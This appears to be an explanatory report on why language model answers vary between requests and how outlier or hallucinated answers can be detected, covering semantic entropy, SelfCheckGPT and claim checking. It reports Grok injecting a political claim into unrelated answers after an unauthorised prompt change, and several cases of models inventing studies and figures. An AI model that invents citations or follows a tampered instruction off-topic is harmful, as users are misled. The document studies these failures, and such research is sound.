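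All of these answers came from models with their reasoning mode off, and no person checked a sample of Claude's labels. The prompts asked for facts, so they say little about how a firm position on a disputed matter would affect the rest of an answer. (Chakrabarti also reports that a common detection method responds less to the later errors than to the first.)

### Text that the user does not see

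Up to this point, the model has received the same input every time. In a commercial assistant, the question is only part of the input, and the probability of an answer depends on all of it:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{system prompt}, \text{memory}, \text{retrieved text}, \text{question})$$

The system prompt contains instructions from the operator, the company that runs the service. Memory consists of notes from the user's earlier conversations, and retrieved text is anything the software has looked up, such as web pages.

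A system prompt with an instruction to always give a concrete figure would make firm minimum-wage answers more common. But if the prompt were the same for all twenty requests, it would only change how likely such an answer was each time, and could not explain why one answer differed from the other nineteen. Hidden text can explain a single odd answer more directly only if it changes between requests.

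The text a model retrieves can easily change from one search to the next. If one search out of twenty turned up a campaign page with the 3.7% figure, the odd answer would be repeating a source, perhaps a bad one, that the user could read. This cannot explain the answer in the example, because that model has no web access. Memory can also carry over into a new conversation, and details about the user can change an answer's emphasis, as the personas in *ConsistencyAI* did. A company can also replace a model, or test a new version or a new system prompt on some users, without changing the name they see on the screen.

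#### Grok and South Africa

In May 2025, a changed instruction caused Grok to give a large number of off-topic answers. For several hours, the chatbot, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, kept bringing up the claim that white farmers in South Africa are victims of a genocide. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* describes one case in which a baseball podcast asked about the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics. Grok gave a figure for his season, then discussed farm attacks and a controversial South African song in the same reply.

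The reply was cautious about the claim of genocide. It included the caveats that the attacks are treated as part of wider crime in official data and that mainstream analyses find no conclusive evidence for the claim. It was an outlier because its subject had nothing to do with baseball.

Before xAI had explained the cause, 404 Media asked two researchers to guess it. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta thought that somebody had added text about South Africa in front of every user's message. He argued that a subtler change to the model's parameters would have affected only relevant questions and taken much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but thought botched fine-tuning was possible too. His third possibility was a change like the one Anthropic made to Claude in an experiment, which caused it to constantly bring up the Golden Gate Bridge.

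xAI later attributed the episode to an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt that told it how to respond on a political topic. This is the company's own account, but it fits what users saw. The behaviour began suddenly, spread to unrelated questions and stopped within hours, which would be odd for a model that had simply learned a new habit in training.

The evidence for this came from comparing replies to many people on many subjects, and from comparing that afternoon with other days. The podcast could not have worked it out from its own reply, which would have looked like a one-off error. Asking Grok the same baseball question twenty times that afternoon might not have helped either, because many of the replies could have mentioned South Africa, making the topic seem normal for Grok.

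### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same input even when the temperature is set to 0, which removes the random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces the problem to the way computers add numbers.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer gets 0 for $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, but it gets 0.1 for $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$. A language model adds up an enormous number of products for every token, and adding them in a different order can slightly change the probabilities.

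Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common assumption that the order of addition varies because a graphics chip does thousands of calculations at once and adds up the results as they come in. Running one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time, and the calculations that generate text normally avoid operations whose order depends on timing.

To save time, a server handles several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. Each user's result can therefore depend on how busy the server is, although no text passes from one user's request to another's. The server would produce the same output if it received an identical batch, but a user can't control the rest of the batch.

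To measure this effect, the company asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Next, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 gave it as "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first difference was only in wording.

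The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slows the model, so operators have a reason not to use it all the time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts the same explanation and describes adding a deterministic mode to SGLang, a widely used program for running models.

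Rounding differences are tiny, so at a temperature of 0 they can change a token only when the two leading candidates are almost equally probable. They could not make an opening with a 5% probability beat one with 95%. But if "Mia" and "Robin" had been almost tied in the question about the actress, the load on the server could have determined which name the model produced, and therefore the rest of the answer.

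Rounding is a poor explanation for the stray minimum-wage answer. If the temperature was above 0, as it normally is in a chat assistant, the random draw would produce far more variation than rounding does. Batching matters more to researchers who set the temperature to 0 and assume any remaining difference between two answers must come from their changes to the prompt.

### Faults in the serving software

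Sometimes the software that runs a model goes wrong. Anthropic found three separate faults in its Claude service in August and September 2025, each of which affected only some requests.

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take much longer inputs, and users got worse answers from them. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers made this much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Roughly 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

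The routing was also "sticky", meaning once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. One user might therefore see a run of poor answers while another saw none. This makes it hard to estimate the rate of stray answers from twenty requests sent one after another, because the usual calculation treats the requests as independent.

The second fault changed the probabilities themselves. From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. A few people who asked questions in English got answers with a Thai greeting in the middle, and some generated code contained obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

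The third had the opposite effect and removed tokens that should have been likely. The software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, and a fault in a compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) sometimes made that method return completely wrong results, so the most probable token could be missing from the list. In the earlier case of a 99% token and a 1% token, losing the first would leave the second as the only choice, at any temperature and top-p cutoff.

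This fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed a related problem, in which the most probable token sometimes disappeared at a temperature of 0, and had added a workaround. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper fault. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5. It suspected that two other models were also affected, but never reproduced the fault on one of them, Sonnet 4.

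Anthropic took weeks to resolve the three faults, which overlapped and caused different symptoms on different machines. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Its standard tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. It can probably recover more easily from a stray Thai word, which nothing later in the answer depends on, than from a false figure, which the next sentence may go on to explain.

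Anthropic's examples show that a serving fault could produce an answer like the one about 14 counties, but none of them is an invented statistic, so they don't show that this has happened. If the software dropped the token that normally begins a cautious answer, the model would start with a different token and continue fluently from there, and the result would look like an ordinary hallucination.

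Similar faults still occur. InfoQ (2026) reports on a later Anthropic postmortem about Claude Code, which involved a caching bug. Some of the discussion that followed was about Anthropic's practice of pruning context from long-idle sessions. A model that has lost part of a conversation is answering from a different input, although the user still sees the whole conversation on screen.

### Two cases without an explanation

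Some strange answers remain unexplained. 404 Media's *A Question About Disputed South China Sea Sends Perplexity AI* describes how software developer Adam Finlayson asked Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, about strategic interests in the South China Sea, where several countries have competing claims. The chatbot answered, then continued for thousands of words with a conversation between a "Human" and an "Artificial Intelligence" who kept agreeing about freedom of navigation and a rules-based international order.

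Finlayson suspected that he was seeing machine-written training data that coached the model on sensitive topics, and 404 Media also read the text as a sign of hidden coaching. Perplexity called it a one-off bug and did not explain what had gone wrong. The software may have failed to stop the model at the end of its answer. Chat models learn from text laid out as conversations, so a model that isn't stopped may go on to write the user's next message, then a reply to that, and so on. In that case, the loop would be weak evidence of hidden instructions. The answer before the loop leaned heavily on freedom of navigation, but its 20 sources were all American and British think tanks and government agencies, which might be enough to explain that emphasis.

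The other case comes from a ChatGPT user, who pasted about 600 lines of code into a conversation and asked for an explanation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, responded with text about terrorist organisations. Sending the prompt again gave nearly the same response, even in a new conversation.

The user then asked other people to try the prompt. About half got a normal explanation of the code. One got a response about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and a user in Poland got one about Hamas, in Polish, although the prompt was in English. With web search on, a new conversation produced a list of Polish public holidays. Everyone who saw the odd behaviour was using the free version of ChatGPT, some with the memory feature on and some with it off. When the user sent the prompt to several models through OpenAI's programming interface, nothing unusual happened.

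Some readers of the report suggested that OpenAI had trained the model to respond in a fixed way to questions about Hamas, and that words in the code such as "execution" and "workers" had accidentally triggered that response. Others suggested that the system had mixed up different users' responses, but that would not easily explain why the same person kept getting the same subject, or why the Polish text went to someone in Poland. Neither theory explains the holidays well, though the search feature may have used the person's location.

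An unlucky draw is an unlikely explanation for the repeats, because a rare draw should not keep producing the same subject for one user. The failure to reproduce the behaviour through the programming interface suggests that something in the free service mattered, perhaps its system prompt or model version. To test this, someone would have had to send the same code to the same model version with and without the service's hidden instructions, then remove lines of code until the behaviour stopped. The user planned to cut the code down in this way, but by then the prompt had stopped working.

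## Detecting an outlier by comparing repeated answers

In several of the cases above, people noticed a strange answer only because they could compare it with others. Software can do the same by asking a model one question many times and measuring how much the answers agree. Researchers developed most methods of this kind to find hallucinations in answers to factual questions. Some methods give each question a single score, which is little help when only one answer in twenty is odd. Finding the odd answer requires scoring each answer or, better, each claim.

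### Semantic entropy

The best-known method measures semantic entropy, which is how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings. A comparison of exact wording would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as a disagreement. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues sort the answers by meaning before they measure the spread:

1. The model answers the same question several times (ten in their main experiments, at a temperature of 1).
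2. A second language model helps sort the answers into clusters. Two answers share a cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. The software compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster, and an answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster.
3. The software adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each cluster and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are not available, it uses the share of answers in each cluster instead.
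4. It then calculates the entropy from the cluster probabilities $p(c)$:

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\ln p(c)$$

The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. When the software counts answers, the highest possible value for $n$ of them is $\ln n$, or about 3.0 for twenty. (The unit is the nat, from "natural logarithm".)

When asked about the function of a protein called STARD10, a Llama 2 model gave answers that included controlling the cell's internal skeleton, suppressing genetic recombination and regulating the breakdown of fats. These answers fell into separate clusters, so the entropy was high, and the model's main answer was indeed wrong.

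Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on 400 questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real web searches and arithmetic. They left out reference passages because the models made too few errors when given them. For each question, they also took one answer at a low temperature and had GPT-4 judge whether it was correct. They then checked whether wrong answers tended to come from questions with high entropy.

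The usual measure of such a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.698 for showing the model its own alternative answers and asking whether its main answer was true, 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The version of semantic entropy that only counts answers did about as well as the full one, so the method also works on a commercial model whose users can see only the text.

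The 0.790 score measures how well the method detects all wrong answers, including errors that a model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower limit on how well the method detects confabulations, the arbitrary errors they designed it to find.

### A low score that hides one extreme answer

In the invented minimum-wage case, the nineteen cautious answers would form one cluster and the stray answer another. The entropy is

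$$-(0.95\ln 0.95 + 0.05\ln 0.05) \approx 0.20$$

If ten answers had reported small job losses and the other ten no clear effect, the entropy would be 0.69, more than three times its value for the set with the stray answer. Yet economists defend both of those positions, while the study cited in the stray answer cannot be found. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the legitimate disagreement and miss the invented study. With ten answers instead of twenty, there would also be a 60% chance that the stray answer never appeared and the entropy was exactly 0.

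Low entropy is still useful because it means that the model does not usually give arbitrary answers to the question, but it provides little information about the one answer a particular user received.

The calculation also assumes that all nineteen cautious answers fall into one cluster. Single-sentence answers might, but two answers of several paragraphs will rarely entail each other, because each usually contains something the other leaves out. Twenty long answers could easily produce twenty clusters and the maximum entropy of 3.0, and the stray answer would not stand out. Using the method on long answers would require reducing each one to its main point first, or comparing them claim by claim.

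Researchers must also choose how strictly to sort the answers. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the software put the two answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues count this as a failure because the difference probably didn't matter to the question.

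The strict rule helps to find oddly specific answers. An answer that puts job losses at 3.7% should not share a cluster with one that only mentions some job losses. In a later experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if either entails the other and neither contradicts it. That rule would merge these job-loss answers and hide the figure.

### Scoring one answer against the rest

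The simplest score for a single answer is its cluster's share of the total, which is 0.05 for the stray answer and 0.95 for each of the others. The negative logarithms of these shares are 3.0 and 0.05, and their average over the twenty answers is the semantic entropy:

$$\frac{1 \times 3.0 + 19 \times 0.05}{20} \approx 0.20$$

The stray answer's high score was there all along, but the average diluted it.

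A cluster share treats every mismatch alike, however large or small. A graded alternative is the answer's average similarity to the others:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{a}_j)$$

With the invented similarities used earlier (0.90 between two cautious answers and 0.60 between a cautious answer and the stray one), the stray answer scores 0.60 and each of the others 0.88. The gap is clear even though the average over all pairs was high, at 0.87. In practice the gap could be much smaller, because embeddings mostly reflect the general subject of a text. If the stray answer also contained four paragraphs of the usual caution around its invented figure, its similarity to the others could be close to normal.

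### Checking each sentence against other samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed a method that scores each sentence of an answer separately. The model answers the same request $N$ more times. In the most accurate version, a language model then reads each of these samples and decides whether it supports the sentence:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

Here $x_i^n$ is 0 if sample $n$ supports sentence $i$ and 1 if it does not. A score near 1 means almost none of the other samples support the sentence.

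To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about individual people, and 20 more samples for each. Human annotators checked all 1,908 sentences in the main passages and found errors in 73% of them. SelfCheckGPT detected these sentences with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.934, compared with 0.875 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. Random guessing would score 0.73, the share of sentences with errors.

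SelfCheckGPT scored much lower on a harder task, which was to find entirely wrong sentences in passages that were not wholly made up. It scored 0.53 against 0.30 for chance, a larger margin than on the easier task. This task is closer to the minimum-wage case, because an answer with an invented study may be sound in other respects.

A cheaper version replaces the question about support with a small model that estimates whether a sample contradicts the sentence. Its score on the main test was nearly as high (0.925), but it could have trouble with the stray minimum-wage answer. The nineteen cautious answers never mention a 2016 study of 14 counties, so they neither support the claim nor contradict it. Asked about support, a language model should say no nineteen times, for a score of 1. The cheaper version uses only the values for entailment and contradiction, $z_e$ and $z_c$, and leaves out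 the neutral option:

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}}$$

When neither label fits, the result depends on which of two low values happens to be higher. Unsupported details are often additions that fit neither label, so it seems safer to check for support.

The cheapest version counts words. It finds the word in each sentence that is rarest across the samples, and it scored 0.856 on the main test. *SelfCheck-Eval* describes a similar method, which estimates the probability of a token $t$ as

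$$\hat p(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t)+1}{T+|V|}$$

where $T$ is the total number of tokens in all the answers and $|V|$ is the number of different ones. Suppose the twenty minimum-wage answers contain 4,000 tokens, of which 800 are different. A word that appears 60 times, such as "employment", gets a probability of 61 in 4,800, and "counties", which appears once, gets 2 in 4,800.

A harmless word that appears only once would look just as suspicious as "counties". To reduce this problem, *SelfCheck-Eval* adds together the probabilities of words with very similar embeddings. That should help with synonyms, but if different numbers also have similar embeddings, an invented percentage could look more common than it is.

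### Why claims need separate scores

A sentence can contain both true and false claims, as Manakul and colleagues acknowledge. Averaging over a whole answer makes this worse. Suppose the stray answer were longer and made five claims:

| Claim | Other answers that contain it | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of the minimum wage disagree | 18 of 19 | 0.95 |
| The effect depends on the size of the rise | 18 of 19 | 0.95 |
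| Young workers are more exposed than older ones | 18 of 19 | 0.95 |
| A 10% rise cuts teenage employment by 3.7% | 0 of 19 | 0 |
| A 2016 study of 14 counties found this | 0 of 19 | 0 |

The mean agreement is 0.57 and the minimum is 0. If another answer had five claims that each appeared in 11 of the 19 others, its mean and minimum would both be 0.58. The two means are nearly equal, even though only the first answer contains a claim that no other answer makes.

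The minimum also has a weakness, because a single unusual claim lowers it even if the claim is true. For example, a cautious answer would also score 0 if it were the only one to mention that employers may cut hours before they cut jobs. A minimum of 0 is therefore a good reason to check a claim before deciding whether to reject it.

When other answers leave out a claim, Farquhar and colleagues test it by asking about it directly. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Software split the biographies into 150 claims, and the researchers found 45 of them false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions to which the claim could be the answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers calculated the semantic entropy of the new answers together with the original claim, then averaged it over the six questions.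 This method was better at finding the false claims than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of the method's errors came from questions that missed the point of the claim.

To check the stray answer with this method, a tester might ask the model repeatedly how far teenage employment fell in the 14 counties. A different figure each time would suggest a confabulation. If the answer was always 3.7%, the model had probably stored the figure or was copying it from the prompt. GPT-4 often declined to answer such questions, so Farquhar and colleagues assigned the maximum entropy whenever more than half the replies contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear". That rule would also flag a study that a model usually cannot describe.

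### Detector comparisons and their costs

A method's inventors usually choose the models and questions on which they test it. In a broader comparison, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on the same answers from four Llama and Qwen models to 17 sets of tasks. Methods that need repeated answers got five for each question. The ranges below show the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models, averaged over the question-answering tasks:

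| Detector | Extra answers | Access needed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states in words | None | Text | 0.62–0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction version | 5 | Text | 0.63–0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | Token probabilities | 0.59–0.66 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens were) | None | Token probabilities | 0.67–0.76 |
| Model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | None | Token probabilities | 0.68–0.77 |
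| SAPLMA, a classifier of internal activations | None | Activations and labelled examples | 0.74–0.81 |

Semantic entropy did much worse in Li and colleagues' study than in the original one. With all four models, it scored below both versions of SelfCheckGPT that they tested. They used five answers rather than ten, and different models and tasks, including multiple-choice questions. SelfCheckGPT may also have an advantage because it compares the answer being tested with the samples, while semantic entropy gives every answer to a question the same score. The study doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

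Methods that read a model's internal activations did not always perform better. SAPLMA did well, but CCS scored only 0.54 to 0.62. Li and colleagues found that methods based on repeated answers consistently required more computation. The extra computation helped less on question answering than on reasoning and programming tasks.

Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, ranked 17 methods in 80 experiments, one for each combination of ten models and eight question sets. One of the 17 was their own, the Calibrated Entropy Score, which needs a single answer. At each token, it measures the entropy $h$ of the model's probabilities for what comes next. It then compares the average and the highest of these values with a reference collection:

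$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{\hat F_0(\bar h)\;\hat F_0(h_{\max})}$$

$\hat F_0(z)$ is the share of tokens in the reference collection with an entropy of $z$ or less, so a score near 1 means the model was unusually uncertain both on average and at its most uncertain point. The version that needs no labelled examples uses all the answers as the reference collection.

This version had an average rank of 6.29, where lower is better. The best average rank was 6.16, and gaps below about 2.8 were not statistically significant. This version beat semantic entropy in 72% of the experiments and SelfCheckGPT in 80%, but semantic entropy's average rank was not significantly worse than the best. Villani and colleagues used the same 500 answers in each experiment to build the reference collection and to test the score, so the score could perform worse on new answers.

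The two comparisons do not show whether semantic entropy or SelfCheckGPT is better. Villani and colleagues give detailed results for two models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, on all eight question sets. Each method scored higher in eight of these sixteen cases, often by a tiny margin. With GPT-4o mini, semantic entropy never scored above 0.65.

The single-answer score might detect the stray minimum-wage answer, because the model would have spread its probability over dozens of percentages just before it produced 3.7%. But token entropy is also high when there are many ways to phrase the same thing. Villani and colleagues tested the score only on short answers generated without random sampling. The method also needs token probabilities, which some companies do not reveal.

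Methods that work from text alone can need a lot of computation. The GPT-3 passages had about eight sentences each, so checking one passage against 20 samples took about 160 judgments from a language model. The biography method needed 18 new answers for every claim, or almost 130 for a typical biography. Fewer samples may be enough for some purposes. Manakul and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT's scores for whole passages had a correlation with human judgments of 0.78 with 20 samples and 0.76 with four.

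These figures don't show how many false alarms a detector would raise when errors are rare. Errors were common in the tests, making up 73% of the GPT-3 sentences, 30% of the biography claims, and a median of 27% of the answers in the 80 experiments. A detector with an AUROC of about 0.79 might catch 60% of bad answers while flagging 20% of good ones. If 50 answers in 1,000 were bad, as in the minimum-wage example, that detector would raise 30 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

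### Errors that look consistent

If all twenty answers gave the 3.7% figure and cited the same study, the entropy would be 0 and every claim would have full agreement. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not deal with errors that a model repeats across answers.

TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.58 on these questions with the model Qwen2-7B. Given one right and one wrong answer, the method would rate the wrong one as riskier only 58% of the time. The AUCs for the other three models in the comparison were between 0.55 and 0.60. Cho and colleagues explain that the model confidently gives wrong answers to these questions, so any measure of its uncertainty reflects what it has learned rather than whether that is correct.

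The test used a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. A score calculated for each question, rather than each answer, would be the same for both. If Cho and colleagues calculated semantic entropy this way, the design of the test would explain part of its poor result.

Classifiers that read internal activations scored 0.80 to 0.94 with the same four models. That suggests the models contain information about which answers are correct even when it does not show up as variation between samples. However, the classifiers judged answers that the researchers supplied rather than the models' own, and they learned from labelled examples. Across eight models, classifiers trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other sets of questions, which is close to guessing. Farquhar and colleagues also found that their activation classifier did worse on questions that differed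 from its training questions. On more ordinary questions, Cho and colleagues found that asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as reading its activations.

In July 2026, Chakrabarti reported a related weakness involving errors that follow one another within a single answer. He measured the semantic entropy of unsupported claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. The 10,900 claims that came later in a run of unsupported claims had 28% to 34% lower entropy, depending on the model, than the 2,858 that began a run. For the largest model, average entropy fell from 0.255 to 0.167.

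Chakrabarti calls the method blind to these later errors, but the figures don't justify so strong a claim, because a drop of about a third leaves most of the signal. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims, so it does not show whether the later errors still had higher entropy than true claims. The drop is consistent with the snowballing described earlier, since the model has fewer plausible continuations once an invented study is in the text.

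This could affect asking about each claim directly. In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues included the text so far in the prompt for every new answer. An invented study earlier in that text could steer the new answers towards the same details, making those details look reliable. Asking about the study in a fresh conversation, without the rest of the original answer, should reduce this risk.

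### Legitimate disagreement and correct outliers

The tests above used tasks with an accepted answer or a text to check against, so they do not show how often the detectors would raise false alarms on contested questions. There is good reason to expect many, because Farquhar and colleagues do not distinguish between uncertainty in the subject itself and uncertainty from a model's limited information. If economists are divided, a model that has learned the research well may give several different answers, each supported by evidence. A model that has learned little of the research may also give several different answers, and semantic entropy could be the same for both models.

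The rare answer may be the right one, as it sometimes was in the rewordings that Kim and colleagues tested. If GPT-4o's training text had mostly contained the old height of Mount Bartle Frere, the correct height would have been the outlier. An answer about the minimum wage that cited a real but little-known study would get the same agreement score as one that cited an invented study, as long as no other answer mentioned either study.

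A partial remedy is to ignore the answers' stance and compare only their factual claims, such as whether the 2016 study exists. If ten answers leaned towards job losses and ten towards no effect, but all cited the same research, this comparison would flag none of them. It would still flag the invented study, but it would also flag some genuine research, because two good answers can draw on different studies.

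Depending on how they are used, other models may help find errors that one model repeats. Manakul and colleagues tried using LLaMA's token probabilities to judge text written by GPT-3. The resulting scores had a correlation with human judgments of 0.36 at best, compared with 0.58 for GPT-3's own probabilities. They suggest that each model has its own way of writing, so another model can assign low probability to even ordinary words in its text.

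Chakrabarti had more success comparing the tested model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model. Patterns in the differences separated unsupported from supported tokens with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, which is useful but well short of reliable. The method requires access to both models' token probabilities. Models can also share mistakes. The 25 models Jiang and colleagues tested mostly produced the same metaphor for time, and models trained on similar text could repeat the same false claim about a study.

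An independent text is better evidence than the model's other answers. When Manakul and colleagues checked sentences from GPT-3's biographies against the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article instead, the score on the harder task rose from 0.53 to 0.65, and the correlation with human judgments of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. It is easy to know which article to use for a biography, but to check the stray minimum-wage answer, someone would have to search for the particular study it cites.

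## Measuring specificity and checking support

Even if all twenty minimum-wage answers gave the 3.7% figure, the evidence might support only "a small fall". To show that an answer is too specific, someone has to work out how much it claims and then compare each claim with sources.

### Three ways to measure specificity

The simplest measure of specificity is the number of figures, names and dates in an answer. The stray answer has four figures (10%, 3.7%, 2016 and 14), while a typical cautious answer might have none. Software can count these instantly, but the count can mislead. It is zero for "No serious economist thinks the minimum wage costs jobs", which is a sweeping claim, and three for "Economists published studies of the minimum wage in 2014, 2015 and 2016", which tells the reader almost nothing.

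Another approach orders claims by entailment. One claim is more specific than another if it entails the other but isn't entailed by it. "A fall of 3.7%" entails "a fall of less than 5%", which entails "a fall". "A fall of 3.7%" also entails "a small fall", if everyone agrees that 3.7% is small. In *Can Language Models Be Specific?* (2022), Huang, Chang and colleagues used this idea to build more than 20,000 test items from the public database Wikidata. Toronto is in Ontario and Ontario is in Canada, so "Ontario" is a more specific location for Toronto than "Canada". When people judged a sample of 400 pairs, they agreed with the database's order about 97% of the time.

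Figures often don't fit inside one another as neatly as places do. If a study reports a fall of 3.7%, that does not, read strictly, entail a fall of 4%, so an ordering based on entailment treats the two as competing claims, even though "4%" looks like a slightly vaguer version of the same finding. Entailment also cannot rank unrelated claims, such as the size of the fall and the number of counties, or show how much detail is lost at each step.

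Goren and colleagues measure the amount of detail by how many possibilities a claim excludes. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be everything of the relevant kind, such as all people, and $\mathcal{E}_c$ the part of it that fits claim $c$. The score is

$$I(c) = 1 - \frac{\log|\mathcal{E}_c|}{\log|\mathcal{E}|}$$

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. A claim that fits everyone scores 0. To test these scores, Goren and colleagues had a GPT-6 Astra agent estimate the same quantities for 500 claims by searching the web. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.75, and about half the pairs differed by less than 0.05.

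This measure does not account for what the reader already knows. Only one city is the capital of France, so the claim that Paris is the capital gets the maximum score of 1, although almost everyone already knows it. For a percentage, the score also depends on an arbitrary choice of step size. Suppose the possible effects on teenage employment run from −20% to +20%. In steps of 0.1 points, "a fall of less than 5%" leaves 49 of 401 possibilities and scores 0.35, but in steps of a whole point, it leaves 4 of 41 and scores 0.63.

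### Checking an answer claim by claim

Besides measuring detail, a checker has to find out whether the evidence supports it. It usually starts by splitting the answer into claims that each state one fact. "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", an example from Goren and colleagues, contains a nationality, a profession and a date of birth. Each claim must also make sense by itself. A checker can't assess "This is not considered overpopulation" until "this" is replaced with what it refers to.

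The next step is to find sources. For a claim about a study, the best source is the study itself, followed by a review that describes it. A news story that repeats the claim is much weaker evidence, especially if its author got the claim from a chatbot.

The checker then judges whether the sources support each claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. Many systems give the last two the same label. Goren and colleagues' checker, for example, searches Wikipedia and labels a claim "unsupported" whether a page refutes it or no page mentions it. One label is enough for counting errors, but a reader may want to know whether a claim is false or merely unconfirmed.

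Here is how the stray minimum-wage answer might fare, with invented search results:

| Claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A 2016 study of 14 counties exists | No match in economics databases | Undecided, but more doubtful the wider the search |
| It found a 3.7% fall in teenage employment after a 10% rise | No study to compare with | Undecided |
| In general, a 10% rise cuts teenage employment by 3.7% | One paper estimates a 3.5% fall in one state, and others find no clear effect | Undecided, because the sources conflict |

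The paper with the 3.5% estimate reports an effect of about the size given in the answer, so the answer's figure is not absurd. But the paper covers one state and is not the study that the answer cites. A careless checker might see two similar numbers and mark the whole sentence as supported, even though the citation is invented.

### How often automated checkers are wrong

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, tested their company's checker on 29,320 claims from eleven collections. Each claim came with a source document and a human label for whether the document supported it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. The checker averaged 79.5%, about the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard. Because the test supplied the documents, it didn't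 include errors from searching in the wrong place.

The system has two fast commercial models check every claim. On its own, each model accepted about 89% of the supported claims and caught about 67% of the unsupported ones. If such a model checked 1,000 claims and 77 were unsupported, the same share as in the GPT-5.4 drafts described at the start, it would catch about 52 of the unsupported claims and miss 25. It would also wrongly flag about 102 supported claims, so only about a third of its warnings would be correct.

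Using two models to check claims can be more reliable than using one. When both gave a high-confidence verdict that a claim was supported, that verdict was correct 98.7% of the time, but they did so for only a fifth of the claims.

Some of the apparent errors come from the human labels. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 test items from 14 collections, including the eleven that Hobbs and Hinson used. They judged 9.1% of the items ambiguous and 6.7% mislabelled. About a tenth of the ambiguous items involved numerical precision, such as whether "1000.3" in a document supports a claim of "1000".

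This may help explain the poor results on one collection, ExpertQA, where all the leading systems in Hobbs and Hinson's comparison scored about 60%. After Seo and colleagues corrected labels and removed ambiguous items, the number of ExpertQA claims labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29. Their corrections probably favour the models a little. They re-examined an item only if at least one model had disagreed with its label, so they would have missed any mistake the models and annotators shared.

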